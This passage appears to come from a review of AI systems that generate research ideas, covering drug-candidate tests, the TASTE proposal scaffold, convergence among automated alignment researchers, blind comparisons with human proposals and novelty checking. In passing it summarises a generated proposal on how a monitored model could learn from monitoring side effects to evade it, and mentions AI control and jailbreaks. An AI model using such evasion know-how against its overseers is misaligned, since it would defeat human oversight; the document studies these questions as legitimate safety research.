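
Laboratory tests provide independent evidence about the system's proposals. In one test, the system ranked existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists chose five from its top 30, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited effect in a clinical trial for the disease, although the system proposed using it at an earlier stage of treatment.

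The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three. One of them, KIRA6, halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for a non-cancerous control line. But two of the other three leukaemia lines were more resistant than the control, needing 870 and 1,750 nanomolar.

The system also suggested three targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at two of them worked in lab-grown liver tissue. In another test, the hypothesis it ranked first matched an unpublished discovery about how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria.

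These results show that some of the system's ideas held up in experiments. They don't show how much the system contributed, because experts selected the drug and target candidates and there was no comparison group of drugs chosen by experts working without it. Nature Asia reports that the team intends to keep a scientist involved in the process.

### The scaffold behind the TASTE benchmark

Baig and colleagues needed realistic alignment research proposals to test whether models can judge them. To generate these, they built an ideation scaffold around Claude Opus 4.6, and they published its main prompts.

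The study started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each described a four-month project for one or two people. The topics were model organisms, ways to supervise models as they become more capable than people, and AI control, which aims to keep a model safe even if it is trying to cause harm.

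The scaffold turned these into new proposals in several steps.

1. **Questions.** Opus 4.6 read each human proposal and worked backwards to a question that might have prompted it. One describes a team whose defences score well on tests of malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, while new kinds of attack still get through in real use, and asks what research would help. The researchers threw out questions that were vague, missed the proposal's real motive or gave away its main insight. They added some of their own, which made 67, and later cut these to 45.
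2. **Drafting.** For each question, the model ran 20 times and wrote four proposals per run, or 80 in total. Fifteen of the runs included summaries of relevant papers, and the selection varied from run to run. The other five had no additional papers.
3. **Filtering.** A model grader scored the drafts in batches of about ten questions. It did this five times with the order shuffled, to reduce positional bias, and the researchers took the median score. The best of every four drafts survived, which left 20 per question.
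4. **Selection.** Another agent picked three of the 20, aiming for quality and for variety across the whole collection, with some human feedback on variety.
5. **Polishing.** The model expanded each proposal to 400–500 words and compressed it to 200–250. It did this ten times, and a model judge chose the best version.

Only the best of the four drafts from each run is kept, so drafts based on different papers reach the next step. The 67 questions produced 80 drafts each, or 5,360 in total, of which 135 remained. One of these would test whether a monitored model can learn enough from the side effects of monitoring, such as delays in the system's responses, to evade it. It would compare attacks by models that know only the monitoring rules with attacks by models that have also seen records of earlier sessions. According to the draft, the hardest problem is that a real attacker would gather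 this evidence gradually instead of receiving it all at once.

Ten safety researchers, who knew that a model had written the proposals, rated them from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical language-model idea, a 3 something a junior research scholar might pitch over lunch, and a 5 the work of an experienced full-time researcher. The scaffold had already discarded more than 97% of its drafts, but 49% of the 1,071 ratings were still 1 or 2. Another 37% were 3, and 14% were 4 or 5.

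Baig and colleagues also compared the scaffold with plain Opus 4.6, and raters preferred the scaffold's proposals only about half the time. Agreement between raters was also about 50%, so this comparison can't show whether the scaffold's extra steps helped. Raters didn't give confidence ratings or discuss their judgments with each other, two steps that raised agreement elsewhere in the project. The prompts also gave both sets of proposals a similar style, which may have helped the plain model.

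The grader is another weak point. Opus 4.6, which did the filtering, was no better than chance at predicting researchers' preferences on the finished benchmark. The filtering could still have been useful, because the benchmark contains only proposals that passed it, and telling two of those apart is harder than spotting a bad draft. The grader also had the human proposals and criteria from experienced researchers in its prompt. Even so, the true correlation in the filtering step may be closer to the weak end of the table above.

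### What the prompts warn against

The scaffold's prompts include a list of common mistakes, which the researchers developed by reading many generated proposals and adjusting the instructions. The list reflects one team's experience, and they didn't measure how often each mistake occurs.

They describe organising an idea around invented categories as "the most common and most damaging LLM proposal habit". Such a proposal might divide sycophancy into four types and measure each one, without making any claim that an experiment could prove wrong. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues anonymously entered a proposal from an earlier scaffold in the selection round for the same fellowship. It began by sorting ways to make a model's written reasoning more faithful into four categories, which it would then test and combine. The selectors ranked it last of 74. The proposal fits the description well,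 but one case can't show that the categories caused the low ranking.

Another listed mistake is skipping the hardest step, for instance by relying on a model that conceals its beliefs without explaining how to build one. The prompts require a plan for any such missing piece, and an approach as strong as the overall idea. The grader also marks down proposals that default to familiar techniques such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each proposal should make clear to a skeptical reader what they would do differently depending on the result.

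The prompts also discourage studying failures that nobody has observed, and call for evidence that a phenomenon occurs before a project is built around it. This guards against a model inventing a plausible danger and then designing an elaborate test for it. In alignment, however, some of the failures that matter most may appear only in future systems. The drafting prompt partly makes up for this by describing possible futures and telling the model to reason backwards from them, but a strict grader could still reject a good proposal about a failure that hasn't happened yet.

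Other instructions require the model to plan for one or two researchers, four months and $10,000 a month of computing, and to avoid words such as "systematic" and "taxonomy", which make text sound machine-written. Banning these words may make a proposal harder to recognise as a model's work, but it does not improve the idea.

### Quality against novelty

Baig and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in how they selected the final proposals. Their quality score for a draft $p$ was its similarity to the nearest of the human proposals, $H$:

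$$q(p) = \max_{h \in H} \text{similarity}(p, h)$$

A model rated similarity on a scale from 1 (a different area of AI safety) to 5 (the same project in other words). The researchers judged that selecting high-scoring drafts raised quality but lowered novelty compared with the human work, though they give no figures for either effect.

The score is a reasonable measure of quality for a benchmark of strong machine proposals because an experienced researcher had already thought each of the human proposals worth pitching. The drafting model couldn't simply copy them, since it saw summaries of only two, both on topics other than the question at hand. When a draft scored high, the model had therefore come up with something like a professional's idea mostly on its own.

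The same score is a poor guide for a researcher who wants an idea that others have missed, because it favours drafts closest to what people have already proposed. An original draft may get the same low score as an irrelevant one. It might be better to keep drafts with middling scores, which share a topic with a human proposal but address a different question, though the researchers report no test of that. The method also requires a collection of good proposals, which a team starting on a new topic may not have.

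### Why the ideas converge

The strongest evidence that AI-generated research ideas resemble each other comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Its AARs, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed and tested training methods for ten alignment failures. Before each training run, an AAR wrote a short paper that explained its motivation, method and data and cited at least five earlier works. The system locked the paper so that the AAR couldn't rewrite its reasons after seeing the result. This left 1,601 proposals to compare.

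Of the sycophancy proposals, 98% were to train the model on examples of its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach derived from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, which here means harmful or covert attempts to gain an advantage, 95% of the proposals were to train the model on preferences between pairs of answers, mostly with DPO. The researchers attribute this lack of variety to the dominant literature on each failure.

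Other causes may have contributed. All the AARs in a team ran on the same model, read the same survey and could extend each other's code. The rules prohibited training on a stronger model's output, which helps explain why 74% of proposals drew on text written by the model they were trying to fix. Each method had only about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The study doesn't separate the effects of these causes.

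Some convergence may also come from the problem itself. For deception, the best idea from a human researcher and the best AAR method both trained the model to answer a question under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as targets. The human idea concentrated training on prompts where the model gave in, while the AAR method used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement in the prompt was true. The shared mechanism was found independently, which suggests that it was a natural choice for that task.

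The researchers measured diversity by sorting methods into families and calculating the Shannon entropy of recent proposals:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of proposals in family $i$. Entropy is 0 bits if every proposal belongs to one family and 3 bits if eight families are equally common. Across the ten failures, diversity stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while scores kept rising, so more variety was not associated with better performance in this setting.

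That finding may not apply to open-ended ideation. The AARs got a score after every attempt, and for two of the failures they switched to preference training once it worked better. With a conceptual question, there is no score to show that everyone's favourite approach is wrong. Sorting methods into families from the existing literature may also hide differences within a family, and a new kind of method may not fit any of them.

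### Ways to spread the search

Varying the papers in the prompt is the easiest way to reduce convergence among proposals. Baig and colleagues did this across their 20 runs per question and left the additional papers out of five of them. They checked that their questions produced varied proposals, but they report no comparison with runs that were all given the same papers. The approach is plausible, particularly if the literature causes the convergence, but it is untested.

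Running agents separately can stop ideas from spreading between runs, but the agents may still have the same habits if they use the same model and sources. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* compares five AARs working on sycophancy with and without a forum for sharing results. They closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it. Each version ran only once, so this is weak evidence that separation hurts, and it is no evidence that separation helps.

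Different starting points have been tested most directly. The same researchers ran three kinds of team on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers. Some teams had no human idea to start from, some shared one human idea, and some gave each of their five AARs a different one. The researchers ran each arrangement seven times. The teams with five ideas started with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 for teams sharing one, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly what results when ten of every eleven recent methods come from the same family. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the uncertainty.

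The instructions for human-seeded runs help explain this result. Each AAR was asked to implement the human idea first and improve it, but could switch if another approach clearly won. A shared leaderboard showed each AAR which approach was winning. The experiment shows that varied starting points don't keep a search varied when the agents share scores. A system that only writes proposals has no such scores, so the variety from different starting points might last longer.

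Designers can also select for variety after generating ideas, as the TASTE scaffold does when it picks three proposals out of 20, or reject proposals that a judge considers too predictable. Selection can only preserve variety already in the drafts, while rejection can push the search away from its usual methods. When the AAR researchers tried rejection, the resulting methods did better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy in follow-up audits.

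## Comparing machine and human ideas in blind review

In a blind comparison, experts rate a mix of proposals from an ideation system and from working researchers without knowing which are which. This is a harder test than showing a few of the system's best drafts, because developers can always find some that look good. Few of these comparisons concern alignment, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

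### The Stanford comparison

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 natural language processing researchers. Of these, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them. Twenty-four people did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea.

The machine ideas came from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. For each topic, the agent retrieved up to 120 papers from an academic search engine and scored them for relevance. It then generated 4,000 short ideas, with ten randomly chosen papers and six worked examples in the prompt. Software removed ideas worded much like earlier ones, leaving about 200 per topic. The model ranked the remaining ideas in a five-round tournament of pairwise comparisons. On real conference submissions, the same model could tell an accepted paper from a rejected one 71.4% of the time.

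The human writers came from 26 institutions, and most were doctoral students. Each had ten days to write one idea and spent 5.5 hours on it on average. They earned $300 each, with another $1,000 for the five best-scoring ideas. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means improving a model's results by changing its instructions instead of retraining it.

Si and colleagues tried to ensure that reviewers compared only the ideas. To control for topic, they let each writer choose one of seven subjects and took a machine idea on the same subject. To control for style, they gave both sides the same template, which ran from a problem statement to a fallback plan, and had a language model rewrite every proposal in a uniform style. In a small test, expert judges then guessed correctly whether the author was a human or a machine half the time, no better than chance. The researchers did not equalise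 length. The machine proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so reviewers may have rewarded extra detail, the same problem as in the OpenScholar comparison.

Reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 on five measures. They also scored a second set of machine ideas, which the study's first author had picked by hand from the agent's output.

| Average score | Human ideas | Machine ideas, ranked by the model | Machine ideas, picked by a researcher |
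|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues analysed the scores in three ways, treating each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. For the ideas that the model ranked itself, only the advantage in novelty held up in all three analyses, and it was modest. Given how widely the scores varied, a randomly chosen review of a machine idea would give a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen review of a human idea roughly 62% of the time.

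The gap in feasibility is small enough to be due to chance, but the reviewers' written comments also suggest that the machine ideas were less feasible. Reviewers complained that these ideas were vague about implementation, used datasets that didn't fit the question, left out obvious baselines and made unrealistic assumptions. One idea had a step called "Constellation Formation", and the reviewer couldn't tell how to do the weighted sum it required. Another required fine-tuning BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, which few university groups can afford. Reviewers described the human ideas as more practical and closer to existing work, and sometimes as dull.

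The overall score hides much of this difference. It correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). A panel that scores proposals this way will favour a system whose ideas sound new, even if they are hard to carry out.

The human ideas were also weaker than they could have been. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said they came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared heavily filtered machine ideas with fairly ordinary human ones. That comparison is still useful to someone choosing between an afternoon of brainstorming and running an agent, but it doesn't show how machine ideas compare with the ones researchers choose to spend a year on.

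These results all come from a model more than two years old, working on one narrow kind of project. Safety was one of the seven topics, but only five of the 49 human ideas were about it, too few to support a conclusion about safety research.

### When reviewers can guess the author

Reviewers who aren't told who wrote a plan may still be able to guess, and Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) asked theirs to try in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. For each of eight physics and astronomy projects, an expert wrote a title, a background paragraph and a goal. A researcher who worked on that topic and three mid-2025 models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek) then each wrote a one-page plan. Nobody edited or selected the models' plans, but the researchers' plans went through ChatGPT once to correct typing and grammar mistakes that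 might have given them away.

Four human reviewers, all of whom co-wrote the study, gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the machine plans 3.51. With only eight human plans, the true gap could be roughly half a point in either direction. The scoring criteria covered clarity, methods, resources and feasibility but not novelty, and the experts had supplied the research questions. The study therefore shows that models could plan a project about as well as a junior researcher in the field, but it did not test whether they could come up with one.

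The reviewers correctly identified 79% of the machine plans and 72% of the human ones. They suspected AI when a plan was too tidy, gave round-number timelines or cited nothing. Author-year citations and odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs" made them think a person had written it. Because the reviewers could often tell who wrote a plan, their opinion of AI may have affected the scores, in either direction, and the study can't separate that effect from the quality of the plans.

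Replacing the human reviewers with models makes the problem worse. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly identified the author of all 32 plans and scored the machine plans almost a point higher than the human ones. The models probably prefer text like their own, though the study doesn't rule out that they found real merits that four physicists missed.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a milder version of the same bias for proposals that people wrote with AI help. GPT-4.1 gave an average score of at least 4 to 41.7% of the 36 AI-assisted proposals and to 23.5% of the 34 that people developed with other people. The human panel gave such scores to 16.7% and 17.6%, respectively. On feasibility, however, both GPT-4.1 and the human panel rated the AI-assisted proposals lower, and the human panel's gap was larger. The samples were small, but Stanford's reviewers described the same weakness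 in their comments.

### Scientists judging ideas on their own questions

Most reviewers rate ideas on questions they haven't studied. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, avoided this by asking researchers to rate ideas on questions from their own recent papers. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and a model extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing the hypotheses, then had 26 models propose hypotheses from the rest.

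Each participating author received five of these ideas, chosen to differ from one another, and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to adopt them. After the team removed careless answers, 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists remained. That is about one scientist for every 18 papers, although respondents resembled non-respondents in age, output, citations and past use of AI. Because every idea in the survey came from a model, the study can show what kinds of machine ideas experts like, but not whether they would have preferred a colleague's.

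The 26 models included 19 ordinary chat models, five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two deep-research systems. They date from roughly the period between GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3. The chat models' hypotheses for the same puzzle were more alike than those of any other group. Reasoning models covered a wider range, but the data did not support a firm comparison between their range and that of human scientists. Reasoning does not guarantee variety, since the AARs that converged on one remedy for sycophancy also ran on a reasoning model.

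The models also rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that one thing has no effect on another. People don't propose many either, but every model proposed fewer, including the deep-research systems that could search the web. Bao and colleagues write in their abstract that no model proposes them spontaneously, which is a stronger claim than their data support, since they measured only a lower rate. They attribute the lower rate to scientists seldom publishing null results, so that few appear in training data. This would matter in alignment, where a useful project may set out to show that a popular training method makes no difference once the test questions change.

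Scientists preferred ideas like their own. The team measured how closely each machine hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, on a scale where 1 means the two texts match. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, scientists rated the hypothesis about 0.3 points less novel on a nine-point scale, 0.3 points more probable and 0.2 points more feasible. Their willingness to adopt it also rose by 0.13 points beyond what these ratings accounted for.

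Some of this preference is reasonable, because the authors had usually just tested their own hypothesis and so had good evidence about any idea close to it. The extra 0.13 points are a small effect and look more like a taste for the familiar. This is still a problem for anyone who wants machines to suggest what a field has overlooked, because the experts best placed to judge such an idea will mark it down slightly for being unlike their own.

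Bao's scientists also cared about different things from the Stanford reviewers. Their willingness to adopt an idea depended more than twice as much on whether they thought it was true as on its novelty or its feasibility. This is probably because they were deciding whether to take up an idea themselves, while the Stanford reviewers were judging ideas much as they would judge conference submissions. A system that scores well on novelty will therefore impress reviewers like Stanford's more than scientists like Bao's.

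Highly cited scientists rated the machine ideas about as highly as others did but were less willing to adopt them, particularly in social science, where the ideas also got their lowest ratings. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worst in fields where researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a good explanation. Conceptual alignment research seems to be such a field, but the survey did not include it.

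### Comparisons in alignment

The direct evidence in alignment comes from one team and takes up about a page of an appendix. Baig and colleagues had safety researchers compare proposals from their scaffold with paraphrased proposals by human researchers, all about 500 words long. As in the comparison with plain Opus 4.6, the scaffold's proposals won about half the time, and the raters agreed with one another only about half the time.

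A simple model shows why agreement this low makes the even score uninformative. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability $r$. Two raters then agree with probability

$$A = r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

If the human proposal is the better one in a share $h$ of the pairs, it will win a share

$$W = hr + (1-h)(1-r)$$

of the comparisons. When $A$ is 50%, $r$ must also be 50%, and $W$ is then 50% whatever the value of $h$. The human proposals could have been better in every pair, or in none, and the result would have looked the same.

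Slightly higher agreement between raters would still leave blind review understating the difference between human and machine proposals. If the human proposals are better in 80% of pairs, they would win only 57% of comparisons at 53% agreement, the level researchers on the same project reached when they rated the benchmark's proposals independently. They would win 68% at 68% agreement, the level reached after pairs of raters had talked and the team had kept only confident judgements. These estimates assume that one proposal in each pair is better for everyone, which may not be true if raters want different things from a research project.

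Baig and colleagues blame noise for the even result. The similar style of the machine and human ideas may have favoured the machine here too, but when they removed the cases where they thought it had, the result didn't change. They conclude that the raters needed more time and a chance to discuss.

Safety researchers gave the scaffold's proposals low scores elsewhere in the project, but they knew that a model had written everything, so those scores can't settle the question.

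The December 2025 selection round was a more realistic test. The same team used a modified deep-research tool to generate 40 proposals on AI control. One member read all 40 and passed three to the other two members, who chose two. The team put these into the usual format, made small changes to the wording, and entered them in the first selection round for the January 2026 cohort of Anthropic's fellowship. The people ranking the entries didn't know that two came from a model. One of the two came last of 74, and the other, a proposal on monitoring, came 37th.

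The proposal that came last concerned faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer reflects what led to the answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C but its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out the real cause.

The proposal starts from earlier findings that splitting a question into smaller ones makes reasoning more faithful. It calls the range of other possible changes "quite vast and unexplored", and its four categories cover a dozen of them:

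- splitting up the problem, for instance by naming sub-goals
- checking, for instance by asking the model to argue against itself
- constraints, such as a limit on length
- openness, such as having the model list its assumptions

The project would try these on existing tests with two openly available models, measure faithfulness and accuracy, and see whether the successful ones work better together. It would succeed if several of them brought a meaningful improvement.

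Baig and colleagues don't give the selectors' reasons, but the proposal has faults beyond its invented categories. It doesn't address why splitting up a question helps. A researcher who knew that could tell which of the other eleven or so changes are worth trying, instead of working through the whole list.

The proposal also assumes that a higher test score means more faithful reasoning. A model told to list its assumptions may mention the professor's hint more often just because of that instruction. Its score would improve, but its reasoning might be no more faithful on questions without a planted hint. A stronger proposal would have focused on this problem and explained what researchers would learn if none of the changes worked.

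A quick reader could easily miss these faults. The plan needs no retraining, specifies its tests and models, and is meant to produce a practical catalogue for teams that deploy models. It would probably score well on feasibility, and three people who work on AI safety had picked it as one of the best two out of 40.

From this trial and other feedback during the project, Baig and colleagues conclude that, with human selection, a model can produce proposals that researchers consider comparable to human ones after reading them for up to 30 minutes. They attribute this partly to the limits of hurried review and partly to the model's real ability. Two proposals are thin support for this conclusion. One came last, and the other finished exactly in the middle, a respectable result against entries from professional researchers.

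Nobody noticed the machine proposals, but this is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the selectors had no reason to look for them. The physics reviewers, by contrast, knew that some of their plans came from models and had to guess which. The trial used an AI system from 2025, and Baig and colleagues have not reported repeating it with a newer one.

### What a blind rating measures

A blind rating shows how a particular kind of reader judges a proposal in a given amount of time. This is useful because funders and fellowship programmes choose projects in much the same way. If a system's proposals do as well as human ones in a fair blind review, it could reasonably supply some of the proposals they consider.

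Reviewers spent little time on each idea, however. The Stanford reviewers took 32 minutes per review on average, and Bao's scientists averaged 15 minutes for the whole survey, or at most three minutes per idea. Half an hour is enough to notice a missing baseline or an unsuitable dataset, but not to run a small pilot experiment, which is often how a researcher finds out that an appealing idea doesn't work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), researchers carried out ideas from both sources, and the human ideas then scored better on many measures.

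Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether one group's best and worst ideas matched the other's. The two groups' choices matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 66% and 71.9% in the same check on finished papers at two large conferences. With agreement this low, a single score is weak evidence of an idea's quality. Averages over a hundred reviews are more reliable, because errors that differ from one reviewer to the next mostly cancel out.

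Errors that reviewers share don't cancel out. If most reviewers mistake unfamiliar wording for originality, the machine ideas will get a higher average novelty score, and adding reviewers will make this mistaken result look more certain. Having a model rewrite every proposal in one style removes some of these cues, but an unfamiliar name for an ordinary step is part of the proposal's content, so it stays in the rewritten version.

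Baig and colleagues also looked at why safety researchers disagree. They recorded conversations between pairs of raters and had a model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. One rater had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, both had found it confusing in 6%, and one didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%. Better writing and more reading time might resolve many of these disagreements.

Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Rereading the proposal won't settle either kind of difference. An experiment might settle some disputes about technique, but not those about how future AI systems will behave.

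Gaps in a reviewer's reading matter most for novelty, the measure on which the machine ideas did best. In 80 of the Stanford study's 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to an existing paper to support a complaint about novelty. The study doesn't show how many relevant papers reviewers missed in the rest.

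## Checking whether an idea is new

Si and colleagues published four of their agent's proposals as examples. One, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to estimate how confident a language model is in its answers. It had passed the agent's novelty filter, and the study's reviewers did not flag it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, showed that it matches, step by step, a method that Lin, Trivedi and Sun published in 2023. The proposal's "resonance graph" is the earlier paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. Lin, Trivedi and Sun agreed that the two methods were the same.

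A high novelty rating only shows that the raters did not recognise the idea. Even raters who have read the relevant paper may not recognise its idea when it is described in unfamiliar terms.

### What experts found when they looked for sources

Gupta and Pruthi told 13 language-processing researchers to assume that each document had copied something, and to find the source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals made with the Stanford agent's code, the four published examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. For the new proposals, the researchers named topics they knew well, received five proposals on each topic, and assessed three of them.

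They scored similarity from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers one-to-one, and a 4 meant that a significant part of it came from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source papers' authors about every document scored 4 or 5 and adjusted the scores based on their replies. Twelve documents, or 24%, kept a 4 or 5. Including another six with such scores, whose source authors they could not reach, raises the share to 36%.

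Confirmed copying or close borrowing was more common in the documents that developers had chosen to showcase (five of 14) than in the new proposals (seven of 36), though these numbers are small.

The true rate could be higher, because experts with limited time will miss some sources. It could also be lower, because people told to expect plagiarism tend to find it, and source authors lowered four scores by two points or more. More importantly, nobody searched human proposals in the same way. People also reinvent published methods without knowing it, so the study shows that the problem is common in machine proposals, but not that it is more common than in human ones.

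*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that the problem is intrinsic to how models generate text, because they repeat what they learned without any record of where it came from. There is good evidence that models reproduce passages of text. The paper predicts that they also reproduce ideas, but does not measure this.

### Why software misses the copies

The Stanford agent's novelty filter searches an academic index, picks the ten papers closest to the proposal, and asks a model whether any is substantially the same. It removed only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such filters miss so much, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers and measured how often two models recognised them as copies.

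| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and an academic search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models could usually recognise a copy once they had the source, so the main difficulty was finding it. GPT-4o may have scored better from memory because it had written the disguised copies itself. OpenScholar and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, each checked 36 of these proposals and detected none of them as copies. On the 12 confirmed cases from the expert study, OpenScholar suggested the real source once and Turnitin never did.

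Given these results, a clean search is only partial evidence that an idea is new. If 24 of 100 proposals are copies, and a filter catches half of them without rejecting any new ideas, 88 proposals will pass and 12 of those, or about 14%, will still be copies.

Searching for each small piece of a document separately seems to help. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which software had to search a collection of 100,000 papers for the two to four that a language model had blended into a new one. On average, the best system placed 85% of the sources in its top ten results and 96% in its top hundred. It searched for each sentence separately, which worked better than using longer passages or the whole document. The contest was easier than a real search because the collection always contained the sources and the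 organisers favoured blended papers that kept some trace of them. A 200-word proposal also has far fewer sentences to search with than a full paper.

### Asking a model for a verdict

Some tools also judge how new an idea is. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested seven models on 277 ideas from submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The models saw each idea with about 25 related papers and had to predict the reviewers' novelty score, converted to a scale from 1 to 5. No model identified any of the 15 ideas that scored 1, meaning not novel at all. The best models, GPT-5 and o3, were off by 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.86 for answering 3 every time.

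The models' written reasons nevertheless overlapped heavily with the reviewers'. This makes a wrong verdict harder to spot, because it comes with a comparison to earlier work that looks sound.

Some model judges preferred machine-written research plans, and this preference may extend to novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions from models with questions taken from real papers. The judges rated the model-written questions as more novel, while experts preferred the ones from the papers. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) is more encouraging. A model's novelty scores for a set of research ideas differed from experts' combined scores by 1.70 points on average, and the experts differed from one another by 1.73. However, this comparison favours the model because combining scores removes some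 of the noise, and matching experts who disagree this much is an easy standard to meet.

A narrower question may work better. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) presents the Idea Novelty Checker, which checks whether an idea differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism, evaluation or application, or combines these in a new way. It agreed with expert labels on 81% of 32 test ideas, compared with 78% for the Stanford agent's prompt and 47% for The AI Scientist's. Its lead over the Stanford agent's prompt is a single idea, and the people who labelled the test ideas had also labelled the examples in the tool's prompt.

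In a separate test on 58 ideas known not to be new, the checker identified 90% of them as not new when it ranked papers by those four aspects, and 14% when it ranked them by general relevance. The two rankings shared about eight of their top ten papers, so one or two well-chosen papers can apparently decide whether the checker judges an idea new.

A novelty check should be judged by how many new ideas it wrongly rejects as well as how many copies it catches, because a check that rejected everything would catch every copy. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for seven existing checks and for its own, ClaimNov. To make the copies, a model disguised each of 95 papers in four ways. All of the papers had appeared after the judging model's training data ended. The new ideas were 400 machine proposals that matched nothing in the earlier papers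 checked but that later papers partly carried out. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 copies and 1.5% of the new ideas. Among the seven existing checks, those that rejected more copies also tended to reject more new ideas.

ClaimNov splits a proposal into as many as four claims, each about a problem, method, resource or result. For each claim it retrieves similar claims from earlier papers, and a model rates how fully each one covers it. The ratings become numbers $e_i$ from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (fully covered), sorted from highest to lowest. The claim's novelty is then

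$$\nu = 1 - \frac{\sum_i 0.5^{\,i-1} e_i}{\sum_i 0.5^{\,i-1}}$$

Suppose one of ten retrieved claims covers the new one completely and the other nine only share its topic ($e = 0.25$). The novelty score is about 0.37, even though somebody has already published the claim in full. The score is therefore a poor test by itself. ClaimNov's final verdict comes from a stronger model that reads the matched claims and the abstracts behind them. Giving that model this material cut its false alarms from 11.8% to 1.5%.

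The test's main weakness is that each copy's source was in a pool of at most 20 papers. The test therefore mostly measures comparison, which models could already do fairly well in 2025, and gives little evidence of whether they can find the source among millions of papers. Another weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the disguises and gave the verdicts.

### The novelty filter in the AAR experiment

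Anthropic's AARs had settled on one familiar kind of method for sycophancy and another for power seeking. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes rerunning both searches with a new rule meant to push the AARs toward other kinds of methods. An AAR could train a method only if a Claude Sonnet 5 judge with web search rated its "surprise" above 60 out of 100, where surprise meant how unlikely a researcher would be to arrive at the method from the literature. Each rejection used up a turn, but an AAR could resubmit any number of times.

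| Novelty score of the best method | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Human idea | 36 | 41 |
| AARs without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| AARs with the filter | 64 | 66 |

On the judges' scale, scores from 21 to 40 mean a close variant of a published method or an obvious combination, and 61 to 80 mean a method substantially different from earlier work. On the benchmarks the AARs were trying to improve, the filtered search beat the ordinary search on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking.

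The researchers then ran Petri, an automated audit that tests the trained model in conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The new method was far safer than the ordinary one for power seeking, but for sycophancy it was worse, and barely better than no training. The sycophancy method may have been better suited to the benchmarks than to conversation, but two filtered runs are too few to tell.

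Models assigned all the novelty scores, so these need more caution than the safety results. Part of the increase comes from the search's design, since no method could enter unless a judge had already scored it above 60. An AAR could also resubmit without limit, which gave it many chances to find wording that the judge overrates. A better test would be to have a specialist look for the closest earlier method, as in Gupta and Pruthi's study.

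### Searching for prior work on one alignment idea

Most of these tools search only academic papers. A researcher who is about to spend four months on a proposal can do a better check in a day or two. The steps below are based on the results above, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

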